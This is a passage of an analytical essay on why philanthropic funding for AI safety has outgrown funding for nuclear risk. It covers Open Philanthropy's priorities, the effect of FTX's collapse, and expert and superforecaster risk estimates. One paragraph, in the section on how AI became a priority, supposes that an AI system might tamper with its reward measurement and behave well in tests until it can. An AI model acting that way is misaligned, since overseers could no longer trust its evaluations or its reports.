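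Foundations were spending about $30 million a year, mostly on policy research and education in the United States. The staff saw two possible gaps: nuclear policy work in other countries, and advocacy in the United States. The gap abroad was larger but harder for an American funder to fill. Other areas looked busier:

- **South Asia.** Interviewees thought a nuclear war was most likely here, but universities, think tanks and unofficial talks already gave the region a lot of attention.
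- **Nuclear materials.** Governments treated security as a priority, and it was the main focus of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit with a budget of $17 million to $18 million.
- **American and Russian arsenals.** Interviewees saw few openings for new donors. The staff added that stockpiles had fallen steadily since the Cold War and might keep falling without more philanthropy.

That last expectation looks much weaker now that New START has expired.

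The staff did not estimate how likely a nuclear war was, and listed this among their unanswered questions. They looked at a claim that a war between India and Pakistan could threaten a billion people with starvation. They thought that number was too high because China had large grain reserves, people could eat crops normally fed to animals, and higher prices would encourage farmers to grow more. But they had not checked the underlying climate and crop models, so this was an informed guess.

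They used "crowded" mainly to mean that other foundations were funding the field. They knew the US nuclear security agency spent $1.9 billion on non-proliferation, but thought the government gave little support to the policy research, training, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy that philanthropists funded.

One of the interviews was with Carl Robichaud, then a programme officer at Carnegie. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014) summarises what he told Nick Beckstead, a research analyst. Robichaud thought nuclear issues were underfunded compared with other serious problems. He considered the field strong in research but weak in advocacy, which Carnegie, MacArthur and the Stanton Foundation did not fund at all. He also saw room for much more research on how new technologies, such as cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles, might upset deterrence.

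But Robichaud warned that even an excellent American campaign would not influence Vladimir Putin. He also advised new funders not to start by paying for policy research overseas, although that was the largest gap. American advocacy was a more realistic place to start. Ploughshares spent about $8 million a year in total, so a new funder with $5 million could have made a large difference.

The judgement that nuclear work was crowded probably did not come from these interviews. Of the nine conversations with published dates, eight took place after Berger's June 2014 ranking. The staff had already published a nuclear investigation, and the later interviews did not change their minds.

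In early 2015 Open Philanthropy confirmed biosecurity as its top priority, followed by geoengineering, AI and geomagnetic storms (solar disturbances that can damage power grids). The staff had looked further into nuclear weapons but did not name them among these priorities. They ranked a cause lower if a massive disaster was very unlikely, or if they had found fewer useful projects that nobody was already pursuing. The second reason probably explains the lower ranking of nuclear weapons.

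This ranking counts against the idea that effective altruists' enthusiasm for AI pushed nuclear work aside, because nuclear work also ranked below geoengineering and solar storms, which were not among the movement's favourite causes. The staff seem to have applied their crowdedness test as they described, and in 2014 it made sense. Now that AI safety receives far more funding than nuclear work, the same test favours nuclear work, so Coefficient Giving's original reason for passing over nuclear risk cannot justify the present gap.

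### How AI became a priority

AI moved up the list during 2015. Open Philanthropy sent two people to a Future of Life Institute conference on AI risk, and an open letter that followed convinced the staff that many experts saw real dangers worth preparing for. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to research. The staff were pleased, but wondered whether there would still be enough work left for them to fund.

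Open Philanthropy joined in with a $1.2 million grant. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* reports that this work led them to think AI could justify a full-time employee, and that they began a trial with Daniel Dewey, an AI risk researcher. By September, GiveWell (2015) listed AI as a top priority, alongside the search for a biosecurity specialist.

Karnofsky set out the full case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would be developed within 20 years. People might misuse such systems, or the systems might cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Few organisations were working on these problems.

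Karnofsky had mainly doubted that AI risk was tractable, since work on such a distant technology might turn out to be useless. He came to think researchers could already study some of the problems. For example, developers train some AI systems by rewarding them with a score. A capable system might learn to tamper with whatever measures the score instead of doing the task, and it might behave well in tests because it had not yet found a way to tamper. Researchers could start looking for training methods that avoid this problem before more powerful AI existed.

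Karnofsky admitted that there were few good grants ready to make in AI risk. Normally this would have counted against a cause, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify spending senior staff time on building the field. Nuclear policy already had experienced grantees and a famous success in the Nunn-Lugar programme, but it also had other funders, and Open Philanthropy was looking for a field it could help to create.

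### What the network contributed

Karnofsky's account of his change of mind is the best evidence of how much effective altruism influenced the choice. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that people who later joined the movement introduced him to AI risk in 2007. He found the subject fascinating but did not act on it. He assumed that if the argument were sound, more experts would endorse it, and in 2012 he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

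Karnofsky began to reconsider AI risk after moving to San Francisco in 2013. People who worked in AI told him that most of their colleagues had no interest in it and did not necessarily have good reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem.

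Karnofsky also came to trust effective altruists more, which made him more inclined to believe their arguments. He called his changing social circle a "relatively minor" factor and mentioned that he shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute.

A person who heard an argument for years and publicly rejected it was not simply following his friends, and the events that changed his mind came partly from outside the movement. Still, this is one decision-maker's account of his own reasons, written after the decision, and people can misjudge how much their friends influence them.

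Karnofsky recognised that Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber". To test their thinking, staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, and had spoken with 25 when he wrote. Most of those with a view seemed supportive. But most had spent little time on the question, and a few well-known people whom the staff expected to be sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were a useful check for obvious mistakes, though they couldn't show that experts had examined the case and accepted it.

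The network most clearly influenced how much attention each risk received. By 2016, Karnofsky had been discussing AI risk with committed advocates for nine years, and some of them became his advisers and colleagues. Dewey, for instance, had worked at Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute. The nuclear investigation was based on a dozen interviews and some reading. AI's advocates had many chances to answer Karnofsky's objections, while nuclear specialists had roughly one conversation each. Even when the criteria are fair, a cause discussed for years has a better chance of overcoming its early weaknesses.

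### Longview's nuclear programme and the fall of FTX

MacArthur's departure weakened the crowding argument, and some effective altruists noticed. In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, *Why aren't EA funders funding the NTI?* (Young, 2022) asked why nobody in the movement had replaced MacArthur's money. ("EA" is effective altruism and "NTI" is the Nuclear Threat Initiative.) Some replies suggested that MacArthur might have had good reasons to leave, or that funders needed time to find the best groups. One person knew of at least one EA funder that had seriously considered supporting the NTI.

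Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guessed that donations to the initiative might do 1% to 10% as much good as donations to the movement's Long-Term Future Fund. That would still make them better than about 99% of charitable giving, but not good enough for donors focused on humanity's long-term future.

In December 2021, before the invasion, Longview Philanthropy had already started looking for nuclear grants to make because of MacArthur's exit. When Longview announced its programme in 2022, its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, mainly for work on policies that would make a conflict less likely to escalate to nuclear war. It also hired Robichaud, the Carnegie programme officer whom Open Philanthropy had interviewed in 2014. The programme had no fixed budget, but Longview expected to be able to make $10 million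 of grants if it found good opportunities, and more if the early work went well.

The FTX Future Fund was expected to supply about $10 million a year. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and other founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Beckstead was its chief executive. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar, requiring more expected good per dollar from each grant, and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. Longview's nuclear programme had about $500,000 to give in 2023, a twentieth of what it had hoped to spend in a year.

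The network was therefore willing to fund nuclear work once the largest existing funder left, as one would expect from its criteria. Most of that money never arrived because one donor's fortune then collapsed. AI safety groups also lost a major donor, but they could still seek money from Open Philanthropy.

The planned programme failed because FTX collapsed, but Open Philanthropy could have replaced the missing money. The shortfall was about $9.5 million, roughly a fifth of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. Nobody in the network covered the shortfall because Open Philanthropy preferred to put its money elsewhere.

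The full programme would have mattered a great deal to nuclear groups, since $10 million a year is two-thirds of what MacArthur had been giving. It would have had much less effect on the funding gap, since adding $10 million to nuclear funding in 2025 would have lowered the ratio of AI to nuclear funding from 12.6 to about 10.

### Todd's case for smaller donors

In 2024 Todd argued that nuclear work was a promising opportunity for smaller donors. He put the field's annual philanthropic funding at about $30 million after MacArthur's exit, less than a third of the budget of the film *Oppenheimer*. Experienced people were going to lose their jobs just as the danger seemed to be growing. With $3 million a year or more, Robichaud and his colleague Matthew Gentzel could fund the best of the projects MacArthur had left behind and look for others the field had missed.

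Todd did not think Open Philanthropy was obviously making a mistake. He was unsure whether nuclear grants would do more good than AI safety or biosecurity grants, and acknowledged doubts about tractability. He thought the opportunity would appeal most to people who were sceptical about AI safety but still worried about catastrophes. It also suited donors who wanted to specialise, because a few million dollars would make them important in a small field.

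This division of labour makes sense if donors disagree about AI. It is less convincing for a small donor who shares Open Philanthropy's views, because a donor can be important to one field and still do more good in another. For that donor, nuclear work is the better choice only if an additional dollar does more good there than in AI.

The growth of AI funding makes this easier to believe. AI safety giving is on course to be about 23 times as large in 2026 as in 2023. If Todd's guess of 1% to 10% still applied in 2023, and nothing else had changed, then under the simple formula a nuclear dollar would now be worth between 23% and 230% as much as an AI dollar.

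This is only an illustration, because Todd's guess was about one organisation and many donors think AI has become more urgent since he made it. But if AI grants used to be ten times as good as nuclear grants, that past advantage alone can no longer justify ignoring nuclear work.

### Taking the largest funder out

In Manifund's figures for 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the $566 million that went to AI safety, or 72%. Without that money, AI safety would have received $157 million, and the ratio of AI safety funding to nuclear risk funding would have been 3.5. This result is the same under either estimate of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending, because the calculation excludes that spending.

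Several of the remaining funders also have close ties to effective altruism or developed alongside it. The table excludes them in stages while holding nuclear funding constant at $45 million.

| Funders removed from the 2025 total | AI safety funding left ($ million) | AI dollars per nuclear dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 566 | 12.6 |
| Coefficient Giving | 157 | 3.5 |
| Coefficient Giving and Longview | 97 | 2.2 |
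| Those two, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund | 31 | 0.7 |

If all five were removed, AI safety would have received less than nuclear work. The last row is the least certain, because some funders are hard to classify as inside or outside a movement. Jaan Tallinn, for example, was worried about AI before effective altruism had a name. A strict version of the test would also remove the network's nuclear grants, which would slightly raise the ratio of AI to nuclear funding.

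Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is the clearest case of a funder from outside the effective altruism movement. It gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025. Funders with no ties to effective altruism favoured AI safety much less than those with ties, which fits the donor-network explanation well.

The result is weaker for 2026. Coefficient Giving's expected share is about 54%, and without it the ratio would still be about 19, because several other funders are growing quickly.

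Subtracting a donor's grants from the total does not show what would have happened without that donor. Other donors might have given more if AI safety had looked shorter of money, or less, because Coefficient Giving funds training and makes early grants that create projects for others to support. In 2025, for instance, it gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field.

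### The charge that donors manufactured the concern

Some critics see this concentration of money as evidence that a small group created the fear of AI. In late 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who tracks groups that warn about AI. On Techdirt, a technology news site, Weiss-Blatt describes a "well-oiled machine" behind AI panic. She counted hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

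Estimates of this funding depend on what critics count. Weiss-Blatt put the total at more than $1 billion in 2025 and nearly $3 billion in her October 2026 map. The larger figure is plausible as a lifetime total because yearly estimates of AI safety funding from 2017 onwards add up to about $2.8 billion. However, two-thirds of that is money that donors were expected to commit in 2026. The total also depends on whether critics count all of Buterin's 2021 cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute.

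The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reports a much larger total. It found that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article by Lydia Moynihan quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Moynihan also cites more than $611 million in political giving. The $5.9 billion is more than twice the estimated total for AI safety, so it probably includes unrelated causes. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, most of it to causes other than AI safety.

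By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports the reply that these attacks distract from growing public concern about AI. This is only partly convincing, because that concern could be growing because of the effective altruism network's campaigns, and the order of events is a better guide.

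*Superintelligence* and the open letter won over researchers in 2014 and 2015, while AI safety was still a tiny field and before Open Philanthropy had made it a priority. Open Philanthropy's money therefore could not have caused that change in opinion. The critics are right that a small network pays for most AI safety work, but their suggestion that its money created the concern does not fit this history.

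Money alone also does not reliably create public alarm. MacArthur spent far more on nuclear security than AI safety received before 2021, yet most Americans did not see nuclear weapons as a major concern when Robichaud spoke to Open Philanthropy. The comparison is imperfect because MacArthur funded research, not advocacy.

The critics have a stronger case about recent years. Coefficient Giving and its allies now fund many of the people who study AI risk, advise governments and train newcomers. Those people may be right, and most of them probably believed in the danger before anyone paid them. But funders choose whom to support, and someone who decides that the risk is small has less reason to stay in the field. So agreement among grantees is weaker evidence of the danger than the reaction of independent researchers was in 2014.

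The network explains who funds AI safety much better than why those donors chose AI. Its members introduced Karnofsky to the idea and kept raising it with him for years, but nuclear work lost priority mainly because other foundations were already funding it. That reason no longer applies, and Open Philanthropy's nuclear investigation included no estimate of the chance of nuclear war to compare with Karnofsky's 10% for transformative AI. To judge whether AI is still the better choice, a donor needs estimates of both risks, preferably from people employed in neither field.

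## What forecasters and experts estimate for AI and nuclear risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most careful attempt to estimate both risks together. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran it from June to October 2022. Participants answered questions about AI and nuclear weapons using the same dates and definitions of disaster. If donors prefer to fund work on AI because published estimates rate it as the greater risk, these forecasts should rank AI clearly above nuclear weapons.

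### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about politics and economics over a few months. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate, or threats to humanity in general.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
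2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The institute put superforecasters and experts in mixed teams, so that they could try to persuade each other.
4. Teams read other teams' arguments, and everyone submitted final forecasts.

Participants in the tournament typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses their forecasts of biological disasters.

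Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so for dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer, and score better the closer they come. People who do well at this also tend to make better short-range forecasts, though nobody knows whether the same is true for forecasts decades ahead. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

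Karger, the economist who led the project, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the team asked about two levels of harm. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. "Catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people today, died within five years.

### AI leads on extinction but not always on catastrophe

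The table shows each group's median forecast for 2100. The expert figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists, and those for nuclear weapons come from 13 nuclear specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI risk divided by nuclear risk | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
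| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| AI risk divided by nuclear risk | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Superforecasters and experts both rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Experts also thought an AI catastrophe slightly more likely than a nuclear one, but superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. The superforecasters' estimates are easier to compare because the same 88 people estimated both risks. Different specialists estimated each risk for the expert group, and either set might have exaggerated the importance of its own subject.

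The order changes because forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to lead to extinction. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. The experts' estimates give 25% for AI and 7% for nuclear weapons, and the superforecasters' give 18% and 2%. An AI system capable of killing a tenth of humanity might go on to kill more people, but participants pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that people on remote islands or in the Arctic would probably survive.

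The choice of date also matters. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5% for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for AI, while the experts put it at 1% and 0.35%. In 2022, a donor worried about the next eight years would have found more support for nuclear work than for AI work in these estimates.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000. The institute then asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody yet spent anything on these risks. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded at the time but thought it should receive less than nuclear risk overall.

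The tournament's results therefore support choosing AI over nuclear risk for donors who care most about extinction, as many effective altruists do. They support that choice much less for donors who mainly want to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths.

### Why the groups did not agree

The institute hoped that months of argument would bring the estimates closer together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

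The teams disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive this century and about how it could kill so many people. Sceptics thought the logistics would be extremely hard, and that an AI system would gain little from hunting down isolated communities. Others answered that it could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or some technology not yet invented, and that it would need to succeed only once.

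Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an even wider split from a smaller project, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their differences. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A donor could justify almost any preference between AI and nuclear work, depending on whose estimates they believed.

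Participants who scored best on predicting others' answers were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, barely above the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave for extinction from nuclear weapons. The top scorers probably had a lower nuclear figure too, so the comparison doesn't show that the two risks are equal. Superforecasters also scored well mainly because they predicted each other's answers well, and many already knew how their colleagues thought.

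### Ord's estimates

The best-known comparison, which predates the tournament, comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Ord therefore rated the risk from AI a hundred times as high as the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters rated it about five times as high.

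Almost all of that difference comes from AI. Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, but his 10% for AI is 26 times their figure. This gap is partly due to different definitions. Ord counted any permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could include a world where people survived under the control of AI systems. The tournament counted only the death of nearly everyone.

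Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI as a greater risk than nuclear weapons, and Hadshar writes that they agree on how the risks compare. But Ord puts the AI risk at 100 times the nuclear risk, while the superforecasters put it at five times, and these ratios have very different implications for a donor.

Other estimates are closer to the tournament's ratio. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, attendees' median estimates of the chance of human extinction this century were 5% from superintelligent AI and 1% from nuclear wars. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that 738 surveyed AI researchers gave a median 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. None of the surveys of AI researchers described here included a matching question about nuclear risk.

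### How the AI forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three about tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

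This doesn't prove the experts were right about extinction. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The institute also found no meaningful relationship between a person's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk.

The error does matter if faster progress makes disaster more likely, and the superforecasters thought it did. After the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Those who answered that survey had put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The two cases combine like this:

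chance of extinction = chance of AGI × chance of extinction with AGI + chance of no AGI × chance of extinction without it

With these numbers, the chance of extinction without AGI by 2070 comes out at about 0.11%.

Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come, a 75% chance of it arriving by 2065. Together these imply about a 60% chance by 2065. Replacing 13% with 60% in the formula raises the extinction estimate from 0.225% to about 0.64%, almost nine times the superforecasters' nuclear estimate.

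This update is rough, because medians do not combine exactly and the 2026 survey defined AGI somewhat differently. But it suggests that correcting the superforecasters' timelines would raise their estimate of extinction risk from AI further above their estimate for nuclear weapons, though not close to Ord's 10%. Most of their disagreement with Ord is about what advanced AI would do once it existed.

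### The newest estimates for AI

The institute now regularly surveys a panel of 339 AI specialists, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them about catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

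| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 with rapid progress. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

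By these estimates, AI is more dangerous than all other causes combined, including nuclear war, if it progresses rapidly. If it progresses slowly, nuclear war could still be the larger risk. The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to take the higher figures seriously. However, those figures come from AI specialists, some of whom found it hard to imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part. A nuclear war that an AI system helped to start could count as an AI catastrophe in this survey and a nuclear one in another.

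Some recent surveys give much higher estimates because they set a lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage.

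Other surveys assume that very powerful AI will exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms humans at every task. It also cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These figures show that concern extends well beyond effective altruism, but they cannot be used to rank AI against nuclear war.

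### The 2024 nuclear study

The institute's largest nuclear study used a lower death threshold than its tournament. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the public said 10%.

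A quarter of the experts put the risk of nuclear catastrophe at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5% or more. They thought a conflict between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but spread the risk across several regions. They gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and an invasion would roughly double their estimate of the risk.

Williams and colleagues also asked how much particular policies would help. The experts favoured two:

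- **A crisis communications network.** Leaders of all nuclear-armed states would have secure lines that still worked after physical damage or a cyberattack. The median expert thought this would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%.
- **Failsafe reviews.** Each of these governments would look for ways in which an accident, technical fault or false alarm could lead to a launch. The expected reductions were 20% and 10%.

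The median expert estimated that carrying out these two policies and four others together would halve the risk, while the median superforecaster estimated a 42% reduction. Those are large effects for a field that donors often describe as intractable, but governments would have to agree to the policies. The experts gave the communications network only a 15% chance of being set up.

Participants then estimated a policy's chance of adoption if a nonprofit had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted. That is about eleven years of nuclear philanthropy at the current rate. For the network, the experts' median estimate rose from 15% to 25%, and the superforecasters' from 10% to 18%.

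These answers allow a rough estimate of how much a dollar reduces nuclear risk, which MacArthur's evaluators never attempted. The median expert thought the network would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points, so raising the network's chance of adoption by 10 points would lower the risk by about 0.085 points. If a catastrophe kills 10 million people, the study's minimum for a catastrophe, this would save 8,500 lives on average, at about $59,000 each. Using the superforecasters' figures, it would save 800 lives, at about $625,000 each.

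The true cost could be far lower, because a large nuclear war would kill many more than 10 million people. It could also be higher, because participants were guessing about a hypothetical nonprofit and may have overestimated its influence. Multiplying medians adds error. The tenfold difference between the two groups is probably the most useful result, since it shows how much a donor's answer depends on whose judgement they trust.

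### Weak evidence on both sides

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Advanced AI has no base rate, so people often break the problem into steps and guess the chance of each. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, multiplied four such guesses to estimate the chance that AI systems would seek power in ways that did enormous damage by 2070:

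65% × 80% × 40% × 65% ≈ 14%

The four guesses are how likely it is that developers will be able to build the systems, that they will have strong incentives to do so, that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that some of the systems will then cause great harm. The method makes the assumptions clear, but small changes to all four guesses can change the overall estimate substantially. Lowering each by 10 percentage points gives an estimate of about 6%, and raising each by 10 points gives about 25%.

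Nuclear war has more of a historical record than AI catastrophe, but not enough to establish how likely it is. Some tournament participants counted no nuclear catastrophes since 1945, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some participants used the "rule of three", by which an event that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly chance below 3 divided by *n*. Here that gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, which is too high to be much help.

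Forecasters can also learn something from near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but they must decide which incidents count and how close each came to war, and governments may be keeping others secret. Founders Pledge combined several estimates to get a yearly chance of nuclear war of about 1%, and quoted a range from 0.1% to 10%. Forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a project begun after the invasion, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%.

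The choice of respondents also affects the results. People who think AI risk is negligible rarely make a career of studying it, so AI risk specialists are likely to be more worried than other informed people. The same is true of nuclear specialists. Williams and colleagues emailed 514 of them and advertised through professional groups, but only 110 people completed the first survey. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe.

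When the institute asked members of the public to estimate extinction risks as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their answers were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, but nobody has shown that this effect doesn't apply to them. This is a good reason to put more weight on the ratio between two risks than on either number alone.

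### The dispute over nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the main way a nuclear war might threaten people far from any explosion. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight, cool the Earth and ruin harvests. Scientists disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how much of it would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years.

The tournament's results suggest that this dispute matters more than the chance of war. Nuclear experts' estimate of catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate of extinction was more than seven times as high. If the groups had disagreed only about the chance of war, the two gaps should have been similar. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one.

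Nobody can test the models of nuclear winter directly. Researchers can study volcanic particles in the atmosphere, but these may behave differently from soot. Some forecasters also distrusted the research because many of the scientists behind it had campaigned for arms control, though they admitted that the scientists may have campaigned because their results frightened them. Founders Pledge calls the science "shoddy" and treats the possible effects as extremely uncertain.

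This uncertainty gives donors concerned about extinction a reason not to dismiss nuclear risk. If the more severe models are right, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074% could be much too low. But even the nuclear experts put the risk of nuclear extinction at only 0.55%, well below the AI experts' 3% for AI.

### Whether the estimates came before the money

Published comparisons of the two risks do not explain Open Philanthropy's 2015 decision to make AI a priority, which shaped most later funding. Ord's book came out five years after that decision, and the institute published the tournament's results eight years after it. The 2008 conference survey already existed, but Open Philanthropy made no estimate for nuclear war, and Karnofsky estimated the chance that transformative AI would arrive, not the chance that it would kill people.

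The FTX Future Fund came closer to linking funding to an estimate. In 2022 it put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5.8% and offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind, though AI was already one of its main interests.

Many of the estimates also came from the same network as the funding. Ord helped found effective altruism and worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. That institute published the 2008 survey and a paper by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2024 nuclear study. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament left engineered diseases out of its main event because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

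Nuclear funders have paid for forecasts too. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges MacArthur's support for the original research in 1988 and Open Philanthropy's support for the later analysis.

These ties may have raised the experts' estimates of AI risk, but they do not explain why AI ranks above nuclear weapons as an extinction risk. Superforecasters had far fewer links to effective altruism and still thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The network's funding also did not reliably produce findings that suited it. Superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of catastrophe, and in the study that Open Philanthropy funded, experts thought that certain nuclear policies would halve the risk.

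Donors do not seem to have responded much to those findings. The superforecasters' AI estimates were far below Ord's, so a donor who had relied on Ord and then accepted the tournament's results should have shifted some money towards nuclear work. Instead, AI safety funding kept growing rapidly while nuclear funding stayed flat.

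## How giving responded as both dangers grew, 2022 to 2026

AI safety funding rose from about $80 million in 2023 to an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, while nuclear risk funding stayed near $45 million a year. Donors who ignore forecasts for 2100 might still respond when a danger grows from one year to the next, but in that case both fields should have gained, because both dangers have grown since 2022.

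This is a fair test only if the nuclear danger grew. Most of the evidence suggests it did, although some common claims about the danger are too strong.

### How nuclear danger changed

In the November 2022 podcast episode *New New START or New Finish?*, Lewis and Stein (2022) discussed American efforts to restart arms control treaty talks with Russia while deterring it from using weapons of mass destruction in Ukraine. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began nine months earlier, also damaged the agreements that kept the risk of nuclear war low.

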